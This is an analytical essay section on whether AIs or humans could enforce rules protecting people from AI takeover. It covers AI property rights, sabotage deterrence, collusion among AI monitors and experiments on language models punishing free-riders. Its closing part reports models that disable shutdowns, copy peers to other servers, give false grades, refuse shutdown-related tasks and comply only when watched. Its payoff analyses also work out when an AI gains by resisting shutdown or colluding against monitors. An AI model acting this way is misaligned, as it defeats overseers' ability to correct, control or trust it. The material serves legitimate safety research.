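Losing leverage does not automatically end democracy. Norway remained a democracy after it discovered oil, even though its government could then raise a lot of money without taxing ordinary workers. The government still needed Norwegians to run its ministries and serve in its army, and the country had strong institutions before the oil money arrived.

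Gradual disempowerment is particularly difficult for this theory because there may be no transgression to resist. Companies can legally replace their staff and ministries can legally automate their offices, often for good reasons. A law could set a bright line in advance, for example by allowing only human soldiers to arrest legislators. A breach would then give people an obvious moment to object, provided they recognized the rule's importance while they could still defend it.

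### Giving an AI something to lose

Human enforcers might have more success if an AI had a reason to keep the rules. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under current law it may have no such reason. They consider an AI at least as capable as a human, with long-term goals that differ from ours. Its owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, since an AI whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI would expect this and try to prevent it.

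A simple game can illustrate the conflict. The table gives possible payoffs in the order humans, AI.

| Humans' choice | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would get if neither attacked. "Attack" includes an owner quietly shutting the system down, which most people would consider an ordinary business decision.

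Threatening the AI with punishment would make little difference if it expects its owner to shut it down anyway, because humans would have little left to take from it. Complying would be worth about 0 to the AI, and so would a failed attempt to resist. If successful resistance is worth 100, even a 1 per cent chance of success makes trying worth about 1, so the AI gains by resisting.

Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a right not to be shut down, but doubt that humans could credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. They think rights to make contracts, own property and sue would work better. For example, an AI might provide a cancer treatment in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. A court could enforce a small bargain like this, but not a promise by humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the side that was destroyed could not sue.

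If future trade adds 5 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, both get 8 by staying peaceful, while attacking a peaceful opponent still brings 4. But attacking is still the better response to an attack. With these payoffs, trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. An AI that thinks humans will stay peaceful with probability p should do the same when 8p is more than 1 + 3p, which means p is above 1/5. Rights would make peace possible, but each side would still need some confidence that the other will stay peaceful.

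The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could trade even with an AI that was better at every task. If an hour of the AI's research was worth $1,000, it could gain by paying a person $50 to do an hour of bookkeeping.

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this kind of argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He pointed out that gains from trade do not mean that a stronger party would gain more by trading than by taking what the weaker one has. The AI might save $950 by hiring the bookkeeper, but earn more by running its own computers with the land and energy that keep him alive.

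Trade also restrains an AI only while its chance of winning a conflict is low enough. If complying is worth 30 and a successful takeover 100, the AI should comply until its chance of success exceeds 30 per cent. Property rights may raise that chance, since an AI could spend its earnings on more computing power or paying people to help it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs would need legal duties as well as rights, but argue that duties can deter an AI only after rights have given it something to lose.

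### Punishing before it is too late

Another way to deter a takeover is to threaten the project that might make one possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state that tries to gain overwhelming power by building AI far more capable than humans. Its rivals would be in danger if it succeeded or if it lost control of the AI, so they have reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly disrupt its training, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. If the state expects sabotage, it may not start the project.

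Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what happens inside them, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

A state that threatens sabotage avoids some of the difficulties that other enforcers face. A capable state can carry out the sabotage alone, so it does not need others to join in resisting. Sabotage also sets back a competitor, so the state has an interest in following through, at least if it does not expect a war.

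Unlike nuclear retaliation, the punishment has to come during development, before anyone has used the AI to attack. A state with missile submarines can wait for a nuclear attack because it can still retaliate afterwards. A state facing a much more capable AI may not be able to retaliate, because the AI could help its owner find the submarines or build defences against their missiles.

The same is true of enforcers acting against an AI company or an AI system, and they may never have a good time to act. Suppose they will act only when 60 per cent of them believe the danger is real and they have at least an even chance of success. At first 30 per cent believe it, and new evidence adds 10 percentage points a month. Their chance of success starts at 90 per cent. If it falls by 10 points a month, they can act in the third month, when both figures are 60 per cent. If it falls by 20 points a month,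 it will be down to 30 per cent by then, so they will never act, even though they would very likely have succeeded at the start.

A published limit could help the enforcers by setting a point at which they should act, before most of them feel alarmed. It would have to be based on something outsiders can see, such as the number of chips in a data centre, though even that may not reveal what the chips are doing. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned whether states could rely on finding and disabling a rival's AI programme. A state that doubted its intelligence might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and either mistake would make its next threat less believable.

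Sabotage between states would also do little to protect people whose own government used AI against them. A foreign power has reason to stop a project that threatens its survival, but much less reason to stop one that only helps a ruler control his own population.

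## Whether rival AI systems would defend rules that protect humans

People may one day be too weak to stop an AI that steals from them. Other AIs might be strong enough, and they would have a selfish reason to step in if the rules that protect people's property also protected their own.

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He had just attended a workshop where most people agreed that future robots must have the right values, but he thought law mattered more. Someone choosing a country to retire to, he wrote, would look for low prices and safety from theft rather than consult its people's answers to the World Values Survey. He argued that once robots are far more capable than we are, we will be like those retirees, with little to sell and a great need for our neighbours to respect our property.

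Hanson pointed out in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that modest savings could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours, as long as property rights were secure. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans kept only 1 per cent of it, they would still have ten times as much as the whole world has now.

Hanson's optimism depends on robots using "the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with us. The main dispute is whether they would.

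### Why an AI might care about human property

Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, develops the argument in *The case for AI property rights* (2026). He would let AIs earn wages, make contracts and own property once they have goals that persist from one task to the next, which he thinks current models lack. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AIs wanting to buy human labour, but Assadi's is meant to work even if nobody wants to buy it and people live entirely off their investments.

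Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything in Alaska, which he values at about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for every other American. They have enough votes to amend the Constitution, and Alaska could not win a war against them. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would then worry about being next, and would work and invest less. An AI considering robbing humans would have the same reason to hold back, and a reason to stop other AIs from doing it.

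Assadi's main historical evidence is the period of "War Communism" in Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks seized land and factories. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also in a civil war, so the seizures can't account for all of the decline. The Bolsheviks were also taking from people whose work the country needed. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that an economy run by AIs would not need humans who produced nothing. Robbing them would hurt the economy only if it frightened the AIs that were doing the work.

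An AI also has to own something before it can fear losing it. Filan asked why a company would pay to build an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answered that the company could train the AI to hand over its wages willingly, or the law could give the company a share. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to give its money away could probably train it to do anything else we wanted, so property rights would add little. Assadi agreed that this would be true if that control lasted forever. But he expects AIs' values to drift over many generations, and wants property rights in place by the time those values no longer match ours.

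### A law that leaves humans out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you would not conclude that he was a thief who might rob you too. An AI could likewise steal from humans and still be a reliable partner to other AIs.

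Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to have ways of trusting one another that we can't share. An AI that could inspect another's mind would not have to guess whether the other was honest. If inspection was too hard, AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent their interests. Humans could be invited to help design this third AI, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we could tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat us.

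They compare a world in which weak humans own most of the property to a city where mice legally own most of it. The city's laws might also require the human residents to obey the mice, who would vote by running across a board. Nobody could say exactly when or how this arrangement would end, but we would not expect it to last.

This is divide and rule, with humans as the victim. An AI that wants our property acts as the ruler. It gives a share of the proceeds to a rival AI that could help stop it, just as the ruler in the original game paid one group to stay out.

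### How worried the rival would have to be

In the original game, the paid group defended the victim only if it thought the ruler was likely enough to turn on it later. For the rival AI, let r be the probability that accepting the theft makes it the next permanent victim rather than a permanent beneficiary. With the same payoffs, it gets 8 a round while everyone respects the rules, 9 while it shares in the theft and 2 as a victim. The earlier condition, rearranged to show how large r must be for a discount factor of d, is

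r ≥ [1 + 2(1 − d)/d]/7

If d is 0.9, r must be at least about 0.17. As d approaches 1, the threshold falls toward 1/7. An AI doesn't need to think it will probably be next, because it would lose much more as a victim than it gains from the theft.

The threshold depends on how much humans own. Suppose we own so little that a share of our property would raise the rival's payoff only from 8 to 8.1. If d is 0.9, the rival should defend us whenever r is above about 0.04. If we own so much that its payoff would rise to 14, r would have to be at least 0.56. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property just by earning and investing more than we do. That would make us poorer relative to them, but it would also give them less reason to rob us. The most dangerous time might come earlier, when AIs are strong enough to take our property and we still own most of it.

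These figures also assume that resistance always works. Humans may contribute very little to it by then, so the rival might need help from several other AIs that have also received a share. If resistance has only a one in ten chance of working, and a failed attempt lowers the rival's payoff by 1 but changes nothing else for it, the threshold under the original payoffs rises from 0.17 to about 0.32. It would rise much further if the thief singled out AIs that had resisted, as the leaders did in Cason and Mui's experiments.

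Assadi and his critics disagree mostly about how large r would be. If AIs could inspect one another's minds and confirm that none of them planned to rob another AI, r might be close to zero.

Assadi doubts that inspection would work so well. Neural networks are hard to understand, even for the systems that run on them, and AIs would not necessarily have an advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned. He is more interested in a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot. But one party could hide a back door in it while building it, and a less capable party might be unable to find it. He adds that even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when they can't reveal their strengths without giving away an advantage, or can't commit their future selves to a promise.

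I think the last of these problems is the hardest for the AIs. Inspecting a rival's mind shows what it wants now, but an AI worried about its future also has to consider rivals that nobody has built yet. A treaty bot could protect it from these future rivals only by staying powerful enough to control every later AI. If the AIs built such a bot, they could stop worrying about one another and would no longer need to protect us to feel safe.

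### Whether older AIs would fear being next

Assadi thinks r would be high mainly because AIs become obsolete. In the AXRP interview he imagines an economy with three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. If the others rob humans because humans have stopped being useful, the A systems will see that they could be next. Filan suggested that the AIs could agree to exclude only those who do no useful work, which would leave the A systems safe. Assadi answered that the A systems will eventually do no useful work either, and will then be living off their savings like humans.

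An AI might have this fear long before it became obsolete. Suppose accepting the theft would certainly make it a victim eventually, but it would benefit until then. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, it should still defend humans if it would benefit for 17 rounds or fewer. If a round is a year and new models overtake old ones within a few years, nearly every AI would have reason to worry.

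But the AI has to care about that future. If d is only 0.5, because the AI has short-term goals or expects its developer to delete it soon, r must be at least 0.43. An AI might also be happy to lose its property to a successor with the same goals. Human retirees want to spend their own savings, but an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible may not care which AI makes them.

Essays on this subject often compare humans to pensioners. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Dwarkesh Patel points out that Americans with six-figure incomes pay roughly a fifth of their income to support old people, mostly strangers. They pay because it is easier than the alternatives. This is about the best case for Assadi's logic, since almost every worker expects to grow old. But pensioners can also vote, and many taxpayers love their parents. One of Patel's readers objected that groups that lose all their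 economic power rarely keep their political power, citing the European aristocracy.

Assadi himself raised the possibility that AIs would never become obsolete if their owners could keep upgrading them, and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought humans would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, but our brains didn't evolve to be. He also thought that AI progress might eventually reach a physical limit. Assadi replied that an economy keeps changing even when its technology doesn't, so the AI that is best at making this year's fashionable toy may not be the best at making next year's.

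Some AIs might still be confident that they would never be next. Filan described a group of the most capable AIs possible, which do 60 per cent of the work while weaker AIs do the rest. For the strongest AIs, r is zero. Assadi thinks they might leave humans alone anyway, because the weaker AIs could respond to a theft by refusing to work for the same wages. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, the strongest AIs should defend humans if that refusal would lower their payoff by more than about 1.2 in each later round.

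But the strongest AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers. Human conquerors can't turn the people they defeat into copies of themselves, so conquest might be more attractive to an AI. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy their own computers first, leaving nothing to steal. Small models may also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, in which case the victors would have to rebuild them. Filan was not convinced, because people protect computers more carefully as the computers become more valuable.

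The weaker AIs would also have to organise their strike, because an employer can replace a single model that refuses to work while the others continue. The tenants with the broken boiler face the same problem, but they wouldn't lose their lives if they failed.

The number of separate AIs matters as much as how capable they are. A thousand companies might each employ an AI, but if 900 of those AIs are copies of one model, they may trust one another enough to rob everyone else together. Each copy would estimate r to be near zero because it would expect the others to treat it as an ally. Copies can diverge, especially if they work for different owners and accumulate different property, but having many AIs offers little protection if most of them want the same thing.

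### A single AI, or a sudden one

Assadi considers three rules that AIs might adopt instead of the present system. They could reserve property rights for a single superintelligent AI, for AIs that are extremely good at coordinating, or for all AIs. His argument fails if AIs would gain more from one of these rules than they would lose by switching to it.

If one AI becomes far more powerful than everything else, no rival can punish it and it doesn't need to reassure anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think this could happen if the first AI to make some breakthrough uses its lead to suppress competitors. Several AIs could also produce a single dominant AI peacefully, by merging or by building a successor that pursues a combination of their goals.

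Assadi thinks a sudden takeover by one AI is unlikely. He uses Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's model of AIs improving their own software. In this model, progress keeps accelerating if software efficiency doubles more than once each time the total amount of research doubles, and fizzles out if it doubles less than once. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that recent AI research was above this threshold, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. But that research also had growing supplies of chips and data. During a very rapid burst of progress, nobody would have time to build many more chips, and the AIs would have to generate their own data. He therefore puts the chance of such a burst at 5 to 10 per cent.

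He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their abilities are uneven. When he wrote, around the start of 2026, models could solve olympiad mathematics but struggled to book a flight. Models have since become much better at practical tasks, but his argument only requires that some gaps remain for long enough. AIs that need humans for some jobs would have reason to use our contracts and banks. By the time they no longer needed us, they would have their own savings in the same system.

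Assadi estimates the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent if governments give AIs property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. He says much of the remaining risk comes from a sudden takeoff, which property rights can do little about. Filan asked about two intermediate cases, one in which a single AI slowly outgrows everyone and one in which twenty AIs take off quickly together. Assadi thought both were worse than gradual progress by many AIs, but better than a single AI taking off quickly.

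### Whether "humans" is a clean line

If there are many AIs, they would have to agree on whom to rob. A theft from humans would frighten other AIs less if everyone could see where the thefts would stop. "Humans" is close to a bright-line rule, since an AI can usually tell whether it is dealing with one. "Anyone who is no longer useful" is much more threatening, because more and more AIs would fit that description over time. The same theft could therefore produce a low or high r, depending on why the other AIs thought it had happened.

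Assadi uses the example of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who initially supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. Niemöller thought he knew whom the regime would target, but he turned against it when it began to target Christians with Jewish ancestors, including members of his own congregation.

Other lines between insiders and outsiders have lasted much longer. Mittal and Weingast describe an American constitution that became self-enforcing for white men while it protected slavery, and later while it let white southerners exclude black voters. White property owners could watch the law deny black people almost everything without expecting it to do the same to them, so their r was close to zero for nearly a century. This seems to me the most worrying precedent, because the exclusion held even though property rights were secure among the insiders.

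Assadi does not think that AIs would naturally unite against humans. Most divisions between groups never lead to war, and very few lead to extermination. In a mixed economy, each alliance could include both humans and AIs. Robbing humans would also be complicated if AIs and people owned shares in the same companies, or if some people had become digital copies of themselves. Filan and Assadi agreed that such a copy could do many of the things an AI can. An AI that wanted to exclude humans would have to persuade the other AIs that digital copies counted as humans and that AIs did not.

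Denying AIs rights could make the line between AIs and humans clearer. Assadi gives the example of Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804, after a successful slave revolt. If every AI is property and every owner is human, AIs would have an obvious reason to see humans as a single enemy.

We already exclude other animals in a similar way. Assadi borrows the researcher Katja Grace's argument that the main reason we don't trade with ants is that we can't talk to them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us if they understood an offer of payment. We can talk to AIs, so this obstacle wouldn't apply. Filan replied that AIs might cooperate in ways we couldn't understand, just as ants can't understand wages.

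Assadi then compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. The simpler kinds of property and contract that he does understand are enough to protect him. But the comparison leaves out the police. Amazon has no army, and the state that protects the seller depends on millions of people who are more like him than like Amazon. The comparison would be better evidence if Amazon could defeat the state and still left him alone.

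Filan also pointed out that pigs have a strong interest in not being killed, and we kill them anyway. People might treat pigs better if they feared that more powerful beings would copy their behaviour. Assadi replied that most people have never considered this possibility, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Filan responded that most people who work on AI risk have thought about it a great deal and still eat meat.

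This example is only weak evidence against Assadi, because giving up bacon would do almost nothing to change how a future AI treats us. A rival in the game defends the victim because resisting restores a rule that also protects the rival. But AIs would need to see that connection very clearly. An AI might expect stronger AIs to ignore precedent and do whatever suits them, in which case protecting us would not make it any safer.

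### What conquerors have done

People who worry about AI often point out that technologically advanced societies have conquered weaker ones and taken their land. Assadi answers that conquerors have rarely taken everything. After Spain conquered Mexico, members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. The rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule in India and lost them only in 1948. According to one account, the Mongols planned to kill the people of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead.

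These examples should reassure humans only a little. The conquerors left people alive partly because they could tax them or needed their help to govern, whereas Assadi's argument is supposed to work when nobody needs humans for anything. The property rights that protected the Indian princes also did not protect the people who worked their land.

The Cherokees are a closer test, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted many of its institutions. In Assadi's account, Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needed less land, and to give up the land they no longer needed. Many Cherokees took up this kind of farming, but Andrew Jackson's government still broke the treaties and forced them west. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises and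 the wars that followed cost more.

The other tribes did conclude that they could be next, as Assadi's theory predicts, but they were too weak to stop Jackson. White Americans could have stopped him, and many opposed removal, but few had reason to fear that the government would take their own farms. For Assadi's argument to work, AIs with the power to protect humans would need to have more reason than white Americans did to fear being next.

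Filan also noted that Jefferson's plan was not generous. It might have left the Cherokees with about a tenth of their land, after what Assadi called a semi-coerced sale. Assadi accepts that this could have been economically rational. Humans might therefore keep their lives and some savings but lose most of what they own. He expects some wars and seizures of property even in a future that goes fairly well.

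Tasmania is the case that troubles Assadi most. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its people had far simpler technology than the British colonists who arrived in the early nineteenth century. The colonists killed many Tasmanians and took the whole island. The government moved most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many more died. Assadi thinks it mattered that the two groups had never shared a legal system and that the colonists found no central authority to negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in the most danger if they suddenly met a powerful society of AIs that had developed separately.

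Even a shared system can break down after one violation. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing from humans, and that a first theft would make others more willing to try. If the AIs act independently, the chance of at least one theft is about 39 per cent with a hundred AIs and over 99 per cent with a thousand. Assadi agreed that this was concerning and suggested that the other AIs could police the thieves. They would have to do so quickly, before everyone concluded from the first theft that the old rules no longer applied.

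### Keeping AIs from colluding

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that we can organise AIs so that even selfish ones would lose by colluding against us. He wants to avoid depending on AIs' fear of one another. Some AIs would propose plans and others would look for flaws. Humans would choose a plan with advice from competing AIs, and specialised systems would carry it out in small steps while others monitored the work.

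According to Drexler, AIs can collude most easily when they are few, similar, free to talk and deal with one another repeatedly. Collusion is hardest when there are many different AIs, each can communicate only through a few narrow channels, and a single defector can expose the rest. Developers have ordinary reasons to build systems this way, since different critics will catch different mistakes.

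Suppose ten AIs check a dangerous plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 89 per cent. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is only 20 per cent. Drexler's proposal therefore depends on making the AIs different enough to decide independently, which may be difficult if developers train them on much the same text.

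Yudkowsky has answered that if twenty AIs much smarter than us could all do better by cooperating, it is arrogant to think we can trap them into betraying one another. They may find a way to cooperate that we haven't thought of. They could also predict one another's reasoning well enough to cooperate only with those that would cooperate in return. We couldn't join such an arrangement because we can't predict their reasoning.

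Drexler replies that he has to show only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing others that would fail doesn't refute him. This seems logically right, but a developer still has to find an arrangement that works and notice if it stops working. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate with each other, but asks how they could protect us before someone builds a stronger one a few months later. Drexler answers that they could help design and test defences in advance, leaving later AIs little to attack.

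In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths. The children use a treasure chest to reward anyone who reports a plot. This works only until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest. If an AI would earn 10 for reporting a plot, 100 for joining one that succeeds, and nothing for joining one that fails, it should report the plot only while the chance of success is below 10 per cent.

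The reward would have to be especially large if humans used AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence that shared our values. Any AI with other goals would know that our success could permanently end its chance of achieving them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect the pressure to collude to be greatest when the work is almost finished.

Drexler's proposal is also hard to combine with Assadi's. Rival AIs can punish a thief together only if they can talk, expect to deal with one another again and know that the others will act. The same conditions would help them rob humans together. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal can expose a bad plan without these conditions, but they need someone else to act on their warning. If humans are too weak to do that, the warning has to go to other AIs that are free to talk among themselves, and those AIs could ask the thief for a share instead.

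## How current AI models behave when they must punish

AIs can enforce a rule together only if some of them will accept a loss to punish whoever breaks it. Researchers have begun to test whether language models will do this, mostly in small games played for tokens and often with models that are now outdated.

### Paying to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, which works like the tenants' shared repair. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. With all seven in one pool, a token returned only about 0.23 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player who kept all 20 ended up about 15 tokens better off than by contributing them.

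Each round, the players also chose between two institutions and shared a pool only with those who chose the same one. One institution let its members sanction each other after seeing who contributed. A member could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away. If six members each spent one token to punish a free-rider, it would lose 18 tokens, more than it had gained. The players could not communicate, and the experimenters changed their labels every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

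| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | 93% | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
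| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The human figures come from a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues, and the share who chose sanctions is from the final rounds. The o1 and o3-mini systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini wrote that it would earn most by giving nothing in a group that could not sanction it. But the experimenters could afford only one run each of o1-preview and the high-effort o3-mini.

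Joining the sanctioning institution did not guarantee cooperation. o3-mini at medium effort always joined, but its contributions stayed at about 11 tokens. In the single high-effort run, players earned an average of 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

Humans mostly punished, while every model mostly gave rewards, partly because the most cooperative models had no free-riders to punish. Withholding rewards can also deter free-riding. If each of six other members normally gives every contributor three tokens, a player who contributes nothing loses 18, the same as from the punishment above. But each member would have to give away 18 tokens every round, whereas members spend no tokens on a threat of punishment as long as it works.

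A later study, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), tested six sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters, in groups of four. The chance to punish lowered the models' contributions in the final round by between 0.3 and 2.3 tokens out of 20, whereas it raised contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo used for comparison.

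At three of the six sizes, the models punished the wrong players, giving more punishment to those who contributed more. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a player who gave 15 tokens instead of 5 could expect about six more points of punishment. The largest model correctly punished low contributors instead. Teo calls the pattern unstable, and the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in the first round but high contributors more over the whole game. Human free-riders sometimes punish cooperators in revenge, but Teo found almost no sign of this among the models.

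Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had models play a game about a shared resource, such as a fishery. Players could punish overuse at a loss to themselves and vote on a common limit. Here too the models differed, with some sustaining cooperation better than others. The study's simpler programmed agents stopped cooperating once the experimenters switched punishment off.

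### Penalties that nobody enforces

AI agents may also have to write the rules they enforce. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of producing a constitution for six agents, all running OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The agents gathered resources on a grid, traded, or played a public goods game, and an overseer removed the worst performer at regular intervals. In some runs, the agents began with no rules, and every ten turns each could propose two amendments and vote on everyone's proposals. In others, they received a fixed constitution that a search program had produced by repeatedly rewriting a set of rules and keeping the versions that scored best.

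The agents voted on rules in 30 runs and never adopted one that told them to pay to punish each other, though only the ten runs of the public goods game had an action designed for that purpose. In 29 of the 30 runs they did adopt penalties, such as cutting an underperformer's share of resources by 5 per cent or, in one group of traders, putting persistent underperformers on a "performance improvement plan". But nothing in the simulation applied these penalties, so they were only parchment barriers.

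Under the search program's constitution for the public goods game, each agent should contribute all ten of its tokens, announce that it would do so, and spend one token to punish anyone who had contributed less. Groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a scale that combined productivity, survival and conflict. Groups that voted scored 0.38, and groups with no constitution scored 0.34.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that an outside optimiser finds the punishment that self-governing agents are reluctant to impose on themselves. But the criteria for judging the optimiser's rules included resistance to free-riding and strategic use of punishment, which hinted at the answer. The agents also seem never to have used the punishment rule, because the conflict score, which counted tokens spent on punishment, was zero in every run of that game. The threat of punishment may have been enough to make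 punishing unnecessary, as in Weingast's equilibrium, or the agents may have contributed ten tokens simply because the first rule required it. Repeating the runs without the punishment rule would help to separate these explanations.

The fixed rules also led agents to cooperate when they should have stopped. When the experimenters reduced the pool's multiplier from 1.5 to 0.75, six agents who each contributed ten tokens got back only 7.5 apiece. Agents with the evolved constitution still contributed, and scored worse than agents with no constitution. Agents that wrote their own rules could see the new multiplier and did best.

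Much of the benefit of an evolved constitution may come from its precision. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) compared three constitutions in an earlier version of the grid game. One made up of general principles (be helpful, harmless and honest) scored 0.25, one written by Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.33, and the evolved one, which specified exactly when agents should deposit what they had gathered, scored 0.56. Messages and other social actions made up 62 per cent of what agents did under the general principles and 0.9 per cent under the evolved rules. Agents that can predict each other have less need to talk, and bright-line rules have the same effect among humans.

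If nobody breaks a rule, its supporters never find out whether the others would enforce it. In 2019 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, McKane Andrus and Gillian Hadfield suggested in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that groups can learn this from "silly rules", which forbid harmless things. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that 80 per cent or 20 per cent of its neighbours punish breaches. It then sees someone break a trivial dress code in front of three neighbours chosen at random, and all three object. The odds are now 64 to 1 in favour of 80 per cent, and no serious rule had to be broken.

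Raphael Köster and colleagues tested a similar idea in 2022 with simple agents that learned by trial and error, foraging in a simulated world where eating a poisonous berry was taboo. The agents learned to obey and enforce that taboo sooner when a harmless berry was also taboo. Language models may need less of this practice because they are already trained on a great deal of text about rules, although the agents that voted for unenforced penalties had that training too.

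### When the tokens are worth nothing

A player in these games can punish alone, because each token spent on punishment takes three from the target whatever the others do. The games therefore test whether a model will pay to punish, but provide little evidence of whether it can coordinate with others to do so. They also have no beneficiary whom the offender pays not to join in punishing. Cason and Mui's game requires coordination and includes such a beneficiary, and experimenters could run it with models in place of the human responders.

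Human players usually keep their winnings, but a model has no use for its tokens, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not give the models a goal. A model that contributed may have done so out of a habit of sounding cooperative, and one that kept its tokens may have recognised a textbook problem and given the textbook answer.

Small models also treat the future differently from larger ones. Teo's largest model almost always contributed its usual amount, even when told that the round was the last. In a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by F. M. Affonso, which Teo cites, cooperation collapsed in the last round of a game with a known end. More capable models may therefore behave more like the self-interested players in Weingast's game, who punish only when they expect to benefit later.

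Such games can show that the option to punish does not automatically produce enforcement, and researchers can use them to compare models under the same conditions. They provide very little evidence about how an AI would behave if it owned property, expected to keep it for years and feared being the next victim, because none of the models had anything like that to lose.

### Protecting a colleague

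Simulated office work comes somewhat closer to real enforcement. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave a model a routine task, such as grading another AI's work, that would lead to the other AI's shutdown if done properly. The instructions never asked the model to protect its peer, but it could learn about their past dealings from the simulation. All eight models tested sometimes protected the peer anyway, by giving it better scores than it deserved, disabling the shutdown, or copying the peer to another server. Some models followed the rules only when they expected humans to be watching.

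Google's models protected their peers at the highest rates. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a peer it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials. Models did less for peers they had worked badly with, but still protected some of them. Having a peer also made models more likely to protect themselves. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when it had a peer and in 1 per cent when it did not.

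Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and argued that its peer deserved an appeal. A developer can overrule an open refusal or give the task to someone else, but may never notice a false grade.

The wording of a test can produce this sort of behaviour. Google DeepMind researchers found that models rarely schemed to save themselves once the instructions no longer stressed the assigned goal's importance. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. But the team did describe to the models their relationship with the peer, which could have suggested that the relationship was supposed to matter.

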